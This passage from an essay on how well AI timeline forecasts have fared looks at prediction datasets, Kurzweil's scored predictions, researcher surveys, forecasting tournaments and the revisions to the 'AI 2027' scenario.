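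At the end of the post, an imaginary reader asks whether it is all an April Fools' joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answers, and then calls it a preview of what he might have to say later if the situation became that desperate. When the reader asks which version to believe, Yudkowsky advises working out what is true. Real readers were unsure because the institute had not formally changed its strategy, but the arguments were too long and careful for a prank, and he had been expressing similar despair for months.

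The April 1 date let frightened readers treat the post as a joke and let Yudkowsky avoid fully committing himself to the prediction. In June he removed most of the doubt about whether he was serious by publishing "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list of reasons to expect that the first superintelligence would kill everyone. Unlike the April post, it did not include an imaginary reader asking whether he was joking.

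## Collections of past predictions checked against events

A writer can make almost any forecaster look foolish or prescient by quoting one prediction at a time. A fairer method is to collect many predictions, put them into a common form, and compare them with each other and with events. Each step requires decisions that can change the result.

### Turning predictions into data

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) is the best-known study of this kind. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of SIAI searched the literature for the study and found 257 predictions about AI, the oldest from the 1950s. Only 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. The others included plans for building an AI, descriptions of what would happen if someone built one, and arguments that some approach could never work.

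Stuart Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a forecaster had named a year with a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year. He replaced a range with its midpoint, and a set of expert opinions with the median expert's date. Some forecasters had predicted superintelligence and others something slightly below human level, but he did not adjust the dates for this difference because the two kinds were about equally common.

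Loose wording made it hard to tell which year some forecasters meant. Someone who said in 2000 that AI would come "during this century" might have meant a range, with a midpoint of 2050, or a deadline of 2100. Armstrong mentions in *AI timeline prediction data* that the list also includes his own 2007 forecast that AI would arrive in 2207. He counted it as a non-expert prediction and no longer stood by it.

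Finally, Armstrong and his co-author Kaj Sotala compared the predictors. The predicted AI did not exist in 2012, so no date could yet have been correct, and they looked for indirect signs of skill instead. They checked whether experts agreed with one another, and whether experts' dates differed from those of laypeople or of people who had already been proved wrong.

### What Armstrong and Sotala found

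Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right. People who predict the arrival of AI get almost no such feedback, which is a reason to expect little skill from them.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", a known amount of work whose duration managers can estimate, from "insight", a new idea whose arrival is much harder to date. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Its age suggested that a proof was probably not close. Forecasters who rely on computing power assume that AI requires only grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complain that forecasters often give no argument for this.

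The predictions varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions that the paper classed as expert, 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts seemed to add nothing, and that recent predictions could easily contain the same errors as old ones.

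The disagreement is good evidence of poor forecasting, because when two experts' predictions are fifty years apart, at least one of them is badly wrong. The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence. A prediction counts as failed only once its date has passed, so a 1995 forecast for 2040 could not have been in the failed group, however bad it was. Fifteen cases are also too few to establish a reliable pattern.

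Predicting the same wait year after year is not always a mistake. A physicist watching a single radioactive atom should give the same expected time to its decay every year until it decays. But forecasters who say they can see steady progress towards AI can't justify a constant estimate this way, because they should expect the remaining time to shrink.

### A misread column

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. It did have a column for how each person had arrived at a prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". This label seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition and laypeople who relied on experts. It was applied to 62 predictions, the same as the number of experts in Armstrong and Sotala's paper. Armstrong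 and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

An expert who gave reasons for a prediction was therefore grouped with the non-experts. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist whose quotation Minsky disowned, seems to have counted as an expert, while the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel did not.

Armstrong then sorted the predictors into four groups and counted again:

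| Group | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, so the data no longer support the claim that experts and laypeople predict alike. Armstrong thought every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. But this range is wider than the original 16 to 25 years, so finding a similar share of predictions within it is less striking.

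Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, also cleaned up the data and described the changes in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey results the list had treated as single predictions, entries that were not about general AI, and predictions the same person had repeated within ten years. It also added some missing predictions. This left 65 entries. The median date stayed at 2030, so about half the predictions still cannot be scored. The mean rose from 2040 to 2046, but a few extreme dates largely determine it.

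AI Impacts also stopped reducing each statement to a single year. It recorded "AI will not be here by 2080" as a latest "improbable" year, because the speaker reveals only that they think AI unlikely up to then and may think the same of 2100. A statement that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 shows only that the speaker thinks it likely by then, so AI Impacts recorded it as an earliest "probable" year. A statement such as "in about 2045" received both. The median was 2033 for the improbable years and 2037 for the probable years. Armstrong's midpoint rule can place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" half a century apart, although many speakers would use the two phrases interchangeably.

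Among predictions made since 2000, the median probable year was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The AGI researchers may have known more about the subject, but they may also have chosen it because they already thought success was near. One group had 13 people and the other had 16, which is too few to tell.

Old and new predictions gave similar waiting times, except that all six predictions from before 1980 fell below the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time, or (½)⁶. However, AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that a larger early survey did not show the same optimism. The six predictions probably reflect who published dates in those years more than what researchers in general believed.

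### The Maes-Garreau pattern

Some critics suspect that forecasters choose dates to suit their own lifespans. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, noticed that several colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers, and expected this to become possible just in time. For a 1993 talk, she compared every public prediction of this kind that she could find with the year in which the forecaster would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

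Kevin Kelly of *Wired* revived the idea in 2007 in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium, and named it after Maes and journalist Joel Garreau. He defined the "point" as the latest date at which a prediction could come true within its author's lifetime, and proposed a law that most favourable predictions about future technology are set to come true by that date. He and a researcher then made a table of singularity predictions. In half the cases, the forecaster would live to see the event, assuming a lifespan of 100 years.

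This pattern is much weaker than the one Maes reported. A 40-year-old who expects to live to 100 could name any year in the next sixty and still fit Kelly's law. Half the cases is also less than the "most" that the law requires.

Kelly's table gave singularity dates of 2001 for Nick Hogard, 2004 for Bostrom and 2005 for Yudkowsky. Critics found several of the entries misleading, and the table gave no references. Yudkowsky's date was the low end of a range that ran to 2020, and he had since abandoned it. One critic compared this to reporting an attendance of 100 after hearing that between 100 and 500 people had attended an event. Kelly did not use the low end consistently, since he listed Minsky under 2070 even though Minsky had once given a range of 5 to 500 years.

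The table also left out Good and Turing, and well-known scientists who expected superintelligence only long after their own deaths. Kelly had apparently searched for the word "singularity", which people with distant dates had less reason to use. This omission favoured his law. The error about Yudkowsky helped it less, because a 25-year-old who expects the singularity that year does not expect it near the end of his life.

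Armstrong and Sotala tested the stricter version on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About 17% would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years their graph covered, thirty on either side of the expected death.

AI Impacts used a different test, the correlation between people's ages and how long they expected to wait for AI. If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of about 50 years and a 70-year-old about 10, so the correlation would be strongly negative. It was actually −0.017, which is practically zero.

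The pattern may still hold for the predictions that Maes studied. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that it is more plausible for mind uploading and the singularity, which might save a forecaster's life, than for human-level AI, which would not do so directly. Other wishful thinking is also possible, and AI Impacts proposes checking whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it sooner.

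### Bostrom's probabilities as a single year

Reducing a forecaster's spread of probabilities to one year can badly misrepresent the forecast. Kelly lists Bostrom under 2004, which was only Bostrom's earliest date for the necessary hardware. Bostrom discussed superintelligence arriving in the first third of the century, which Armstrong's midpoint rule would turn into about 2016. But Bostrom later put the probability by 2033 below 50%, so his median was after that year.

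Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 1% chance of arriving by the end of 2004, a 44% chance of arriving between 2005 and 2033, and a 55% chance of arriving later or never. If superintelligence does not arrive in 2004, a table that lists the forecaster under that year records a failure, even though the forecaster gave this outcome a 99% probability. The uneventful year should lower the forecaster's probability of arrival by 2033 only from 45% to 44.4% (44 divided by 99).

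Kelly could not have known about Bostrom's figure for 2033, which appeared a year after the table, but he could have checked what the 2004 date referred to.

### How graders scored Kurzweil

Many of Kurzweil's predictions are easier to test because their dates have passed. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In January 2010 he told a blogger that the book contained 108 predictions for 2009, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 147 predictions in the same book, 115 of them correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The correct and essentially correct predictions make up 86% of the total, the figure his admirers usually repeat.

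Armstrong organised an independent check and reported it in January 2013 in *Assessing Kurzweil*. He split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people made 531 assessments between them. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, marked the same statements more harshly. In 2020 he repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers.

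In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu used a different source, a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that a Kurzweil admirer had cited as proof of the 86% accuracy figure. Luu found that 7% of the predictions on the list were accurate.

| Grader | Predictions | Share right or mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108, for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147, for 2009 | 86% |
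| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105, for 2019 | About 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

Kurzweil scored his own predictions higher than anyone else did, but the independent scores also differ by a factor of six. Much of that difference comes from how the graders interpreted the text and divided it into separate predictions.

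In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience, "By 2010 computers will disappear." IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* observes that this was plainly false if he meant it literally. If he meant, more generously, that small devices would take over many of a computer's jobs, he was describing something already happening rather than predicting it, and some of his listeners probably had such devices in their pockets.

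Ordinary words such as "common" cause similar problems. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009, and he marked this correct because manufacturers used them in some image sensors and other devices. A 2008 market survey forecast that such chips would make up only about 6% of the non-memory semiconductor market even by 2015. He also counted music players as computers, so he treated a player pinned to a blouse as evidence for his prediction about computers in clothing and jewellery.

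Armstrong tried to anticipate these problems. According to *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, he told the volunteers to ask whether someone who believed a prediction in 1999 could have profited from it, and not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. But he also allowed Kurzweil two extra years and told them not to penalise predictions for being trivial. The volunteers still found slightly more than 10% of the statements impossible to decide.

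Scores also depend on how a grader divides a passage into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, for a score of 50%. A grader who treated the passage as one prediction would have marked it false. If a forecaster gets 42% of single statements right, a prediction that combines three independent statements will be entirely right only about 7% of the time (0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42). The statements in Kurzweil's books are not independent, and Luu used a different list, but this effect alone could produce a gap as large as the one between the scores given by Luu and by Armstrong's volunteers.

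None of these percentages shows how hard the predictions were. Kurzweil often gets credit for foreseeing, in a book published in 1990, that people would use computer networks for everyday tasks, but in 1987 the French already had almost three million terminals for looking up phone numbers and sending messages. As a rough comparison, *The track record of futurists seems fine* reports that Isaac Asimov got about half of his long-range predictions right and Robert Heinlein about 35%, although different graders marked them. Armstrong's description of Kurzweil as an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment" seems fair.

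### Which of his later milestones have been met

Some of Kurzweil's failed predictions came true later. He expected people to make phone calls through translation software by 2009, but apps didn't become good enough to translate an ordinary conversation until about ten years after that. Cars now drive themselves in several American cities, though without the intelligent roads he imagined. He was right that neural networks would be in wide use by 2019 but wrong that genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating evolution, would be used as widely.

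A prediction can also come true for reasons its author never considered. Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely by 2019. Neither was true that year, but both became true in many places in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

His best-known milestone, a computer that passes the Turing test by 2029, has been met on one reasonable definition. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes controlled experiments in which each participant chatted with a person and a language model at the same time, then said which was the person. With suitable prompts, the best models passed as human at least as often as the real people did. Rapaport (2026) notes that some scholars still deny that language models have passed. Marcus objected to an earlier claim of this kind in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, arguing that fooling many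 people for a while is much easier than fooling a trained judge for hours.

Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor uses stricter rules and is still open. In autumn 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, in response to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Kurzweil has not tried to win on a technicality. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the Turing test in 2014, he published his own conversation with it to show how poor it was. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

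His record on medicine is much worse. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years, progress would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. This did not happen, and Luu found that by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, 18 years after his original deadline.

The dates for Kurzweil's largest claims have not yet arrived. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" and his expectation of a singularity in 2045. He still stood by both dates in September 2026, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

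### What collections leave out

Collections of past predictions contain the ones that people published and others remembered, which are more dramatic than the average opinion. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the dates predicted in the surveys were about a decade later.

Some collectors deliberately choose dramatic predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven entries and marked only one correct, a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One of the four failures was a prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025. This forecast was much closer to the truth than the grade of "missed" implies, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

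In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. The general public, AI researchers and experienced forecasters had all expected slower progress. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. This finding and the ledger's one-in-five success rate can both be accurate, because the ledger covers five prominent predictions rather than the views of whole groups.

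The other limit is that nobody can score a prediction before its date. The ledger's success rate excludes six open entries, three of which it lists as on track. If bold forecasts with short deadlines fail first and those with longer deadlines succeed later, an early count will understate forecasters' accuracy.

The problem is more severe for human-level AI. Until such a machine exists, every prediction of its arrival has either failed or not yet come due, so the success rate must be zero however skilled the forecasters are. Sceptics who predicted that it would not arrive by a certain year have been right every time so far, and they would still have a perfect record in a collection made the day before the machine appeared.

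## Surveys of researchers and forecasts that have been scored

Surveys reach people who would never publish a prediction, so they show ordinary expert opinion better than collections of memorable statements do. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AGI. The panel includes AI scientists, company leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters". Most of the superforecasters earned that name through unusual accuracy in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

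In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The institute's demanding definition of AGI requires a system that is on sale and costs at most five times as much as human labour. The system must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

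The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. If the medians are treated as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%, half of the 80% chance that it arrives this century, and it passes 50% only in the late 2050s.

Panelists were also predicting their own panel's vote, because AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of them agree that it exists. Answers to such questions are easy to misreport. In an earlier wave, the experts expected, on average, that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented this as the probability of that scenario and reworded it after criticism. The two can differ because a person who thinks rapid progress is nearly impossible can still expect a quarter of the panel to believe it has happened.

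The panel's short-range forecasts soon looked too cautious. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, in hours of expert human work. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the panel's median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, which was most of the increase the panel had expected by the end of the year.

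### Surveys since 1972

The British AI researcher Donald Michie published the earliest comparable survey in 1973, a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists. Only a minority expected short timelines, but the median answer still fell between 1992 and 2022, which was too early.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) collected 170 answers from AI theorists, AGI researchers, members of a Greek AI association and the most-cited authors in the field. They asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent put the chance at 50% by 2040 to 2050 and 90% by 2075. Fewer than a third of those invited replied, and those who did may have found such machines more plausible than those who didn't.

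AI Impacts has run larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's. It asked others when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Respondents | What they predicted | Median date |
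|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | Adult human intelligence | Between 1992 and 2022 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | All tasks / all occupations | 2061 / 2138 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | All tasks / all occupations | 2060 / 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | All tasks / all occupations | 2047 / 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts on the LEAP panel | AGI, by a vote of the panel | 2050, if before 2100 |

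The first two rows roughly fit the sceptical view that AI has stayed a few decades away for fifty years, but the expected wait shrank in the surveys that repeated the same question. In 2016 researchers expected to wait 45 years for a machine that could do every task, and by 2023 they expected to wait 24.

Nearly all of that change came between 2022 and 2023, when the median moved 13 years. It had moved only one year in the previous six. The 2023 sample was almost four times as large and came from more conferences, so some of the shift may reflect who answered. The more likely cause is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. If so, many researchers had not foreseen what those systems would do.

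### Tasks and occupations

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task. This gap was five times as large as the widely noted change in the forecasts from the year before. Because occupations consist of tasks, a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, so the occupations date should be no later than the tasks date. Each respondent answered only one of the two questions, so none had to reconcile the two dates.

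The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and named one they thought machines would take over last. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. People may also have thought about licences, customers and unions, although AI Impacts asked only whether such machines could be built.

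AI Impacts also asked some respondents for the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and others for the chance by a fixed year. The fixed-year version tends to produce later dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats these effects as a reason to doubt that most experts have thought much about forecasting AGI. A slightly different question would have moved the 2047 date by decades, so that date is unreliable. The shift between surveys is more reliable, because AI Impacts kept its wording the same and both dates moved earlier.

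Respondents can also disagree widely about an identically worded question. In 2025, LEAP's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them put it at around 81% or higher and another quarter at around 30% or lower. Todd notes that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for a result of this kind was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

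### Forecasts about mathematics

Most of the dates predicted in the surveys are still in the future, but several forecasting contests asked about tests whose results are now known. In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned one on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and about half by 2025. Google's Minerva model solved half in June 2022, three years ahead of their forecast.

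Eli Lifland, later a co-author of the scenario "AI 2027", wrote the following month that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress. He moved his median date for AGI from 2060 to 2050.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began that same June, with 169 superforecasters and specialists. They made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and could revise their answers. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

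| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts' median forecast had been 2030, and the superforecasters' had been 2035. Events that well-calibrated forecasters rate at 2.3% should happen about once in 43 times.

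The four misses should count for less than four independent errors, because a forecaster who underestimated the rapid improvement in language models would have made all of them. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50, and they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

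Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Assuming little change usually works well, since most dramatic events don't happen in a given year, but it works poorly when the subject is changing fast, as AI was.

Some forecasters have since corrected for this and still underestimated the pace of progress. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and made bolder forecasts than most members. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He thinks he erred partly because he read the scores on the wrong scale. When each step multiplies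 the score, going from 2% to 4% is as big an advance as going from 10% to 20%.

The tournament forecasters' dates were too late, whereas those of Simon, Good and the young Yudkowsky were too early. Both errors can occur together because the early forecasters were predicting machines that could do nearly everything, while the tournament forecasters were predicting results on single tests. A person might expect the gold medal too late and still expect AGI too soon, by overestimating how much of human ability the medal represents. Early AI researchers made a similar mistake when they thought that a champion-level chess program would have captured the core of thought.

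The tournament results therefore show that people who predict AI's progress don't always exaggerate it, though they don't prove that today's AGI dates are too late. The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### The record of "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, published "AI 2027" with Lifland and several others. It describes, almost month by month, a scenario in which AI takes over the programming at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo already had a reputation for this kind of writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises a 2021 post in which he predicted the following five years with surprising accuracy. It also lists mistakes. For example, he expected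 the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022.

Many readers took the year in the title of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. The subtitle of the Astral Codex Ten announcement was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The complication is the difference between the mode, which is the most likely year for AGI to arrive, and the median, which is the date by which it is 50% likely to have arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030.

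When "AI 2027" came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the authors had tried to write down what they thought most likely, and that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode. A story needs a single date, and the authors chose the most dramatic one they could defend, which added to the confusion about what the date represented.

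In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. The scenario predicted that by mid-2025 the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The graph published with the scenario contained an error, so progress on the length of coding tasks that AI could handle was either 4% faster than predicted or a third slower, depending on whether it is compared with the published line or the intended one.

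Their headline figure of 65% of the predicted pace is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, but they explained why they trusted the lower number more. Kurzweil, by contrast, had decided nearly every doubtful case in his own favor when he graded himself. At 65% of the pace, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become about 51, putting the scenario's superintelligence in mid-2029.

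The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, lists both men's medians over the years in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced that spring.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
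|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

When the dates moved later, *The Guardian* reported that an AI expert had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity". Several newspapers made the change look larger than it was by comparing the old mode, 2027, with a new median or with a figure from the group's new model. Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years since the scenario appeared.

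By April 2026 the forecast dates were moving earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites faster progress on long programming tasks. Kokotajlo now thought the length of task AI could handle was doubling every four months, down from his previous estimate of five and a half. He also lowered the task length he thought would signal fully automated programming from three years of human work to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. The lower threshold alone brings his forecast forward by about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate.

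In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier still in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had added methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and they felt "somewhat more confident".

In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers would likely arrive in 2027. They based this mainly on METR's estimate of how much AI was accelerating work at Anthropic, which they took to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, and only a 50% chance that such AI researchers would exist before 2029.

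The group extended several trends in simple ways and got dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. It also took its existing model, kept only the simulated futures that matched the new speed-up, and got a median of February 2027. This last result deserves the least trust, because the speed-up had been very unlikely under the model and the group could not say with confidence why. Discarding the runs that don't match the speed-up can help correct wrong inputs, but not faults in the model's structure.

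Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, a forecasting group, also moved its date for superhuman AI earlier, from 2031 to about 2028.

### What frequent revision shows

The best defence of all these changes is that new evidence kept arriving, and a forecaster who never changes a forecast is ignoring it. The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later, explained each change, and published the old numbers beside the new. The early singularity forecasters, apart from Moravec, seldom did this.

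Probability theory partly supports the defence. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30%, and knows that next month's evidence will move this to either 60% or 20%. The chance of a move to 60% must then be 25%, because a quarter of 60 plus three quarters of 20 is 30. If it were greater, the forecast should already be above 30%. A good forecast can therefore change often, as long as the average of the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, is zero.

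Lifland's record appears to fail this test. His median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests that he updated too little each time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes the same complaint about the November revisions, many of which he thinks people should have made months earlier. Medians are only a rough guide, though, because they drift later whenever a year passes without AGI, even if the forecaster has learned nothing surprising.

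The case that the method is unreliable rests on how forecasters reach their views as well as how often they change them. Kokotajlo's threshold fell from three years to one because a model impressed him, and no measurement establishes which figure is right. Lifland attributes part of a three-year shift in 2024 to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted such people's views because he thought those drawn to AI safety tend to favour early dates. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) checked his numbers, found that he had misdescribed his own position, and admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

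Moods may spread through the whole field in this way. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), the belief that AGI would arrive soon took hold in the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. By the second half of the year, people expected AGI even later than they had before those models appeared. Each swing may have been based on real evidence, but a full reversal within a year suggests that people overreacted at least once.

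One way to measure overreaction is to add up the squares of all the changes a forecaster makes to a probability. If the forecaster is well calibrated and starts at *p*, the total should average *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the answer is known. For a forecaster who starts at 30%, that is 0.21. Going from 30% to 60%, back to 30% and up to 60% again gives 3 × 0.3², or 0.27, before the question is settled. One such record could be bad luck, but a forecaster who does this regularly is responding to noise. The AI Futures Project publishes full probability distributions as well as medians, so an outsider could eventually apply this test to its forecasts.

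Karthik Tadepalli changed his mind in the other direction. About two weeks after writing an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, he published *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026). He now suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains more of the acceleration than METR allowed. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power, and if it does, less of the speed-up is due to AI itself.

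Tadepalli's other main objection is that faster AI research is evidence about when machines will be able to do AI research, but tells us little about how soon those machines would then outperform experts in every other field, where they may need data that takes time to collect. People who expect a long delay at that stage had no reason to change their view in November. This objection doesn't affect the forecast of automated AI researchers in 2027, but it weakens the second forecast, a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

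Mowshowitz accepts more of the revision, but not all of it. He puts the chance of AI systems working as researchers in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline, and he advises against any plan that depends on whether it arrives by then.

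## Company announcements since 2022 and what checks found

The forecasters who changed their predicted dates in November 2026 relied mainly on evidence from inside one company, Anthropic. Company leaders see such evidence before anyone else. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they have often predicted what will happen and when, and some of the dates they gave have now arrived.

### Altman on the singularity

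In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He borrowed Vinge's image of an unforeseeable future but still made predictions about the next two years. He thought 2026 would "likely" bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and that 2027 "may" bring robots able to do tasks in the real world.

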